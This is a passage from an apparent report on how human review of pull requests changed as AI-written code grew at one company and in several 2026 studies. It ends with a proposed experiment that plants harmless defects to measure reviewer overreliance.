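Human review seems to have declined more because of volume than because of any special trust in AI. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If all these comparisons start from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total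 roughly tripled.

In a comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review. They also got about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. Reviewers evidently didn't exempt AI-written work from the checks they gave other work. An approval without comments isn't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say.

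By the checking benchmark, reviewers with twice as much work should accept more changes unread, as long as they spend their time on the riskiest ones. Reviewers may know which parts of the program are fragile, which customers depend on them and what the company plans to change next, while an AI tool may know none of this. It is more useful to find out whether reviewers used that knowledge to choose what to read than how much they read, but a count of reviews doesn't measure this.

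Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, rather than being assigned at random, and the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Some of the gap may therefore come from a few very active contributors whose work gets little review.

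*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones, and that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person and an AI wrote together closed without explicit review. Fast approval could mean that reviewers trusted the code too much or that the change was simple. People may give agents easier tasks, which none of these measures fully accounts for.

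A company could measure overreliance more directly by planting known defects. For example, it could add 50 harmless but detectable mistakes to proposed changes over three months, split them at random between busy and quiet weeks, and remove any that reviewers miss before customers see them. If reviewers catch 40 per cent in quiet weeks and 20 per cent in busy ones, the workload is probably weakening their checks, although the company would need more than 25 mistakes in each group to be confident. It should also count how often reviewers reject sound changes.
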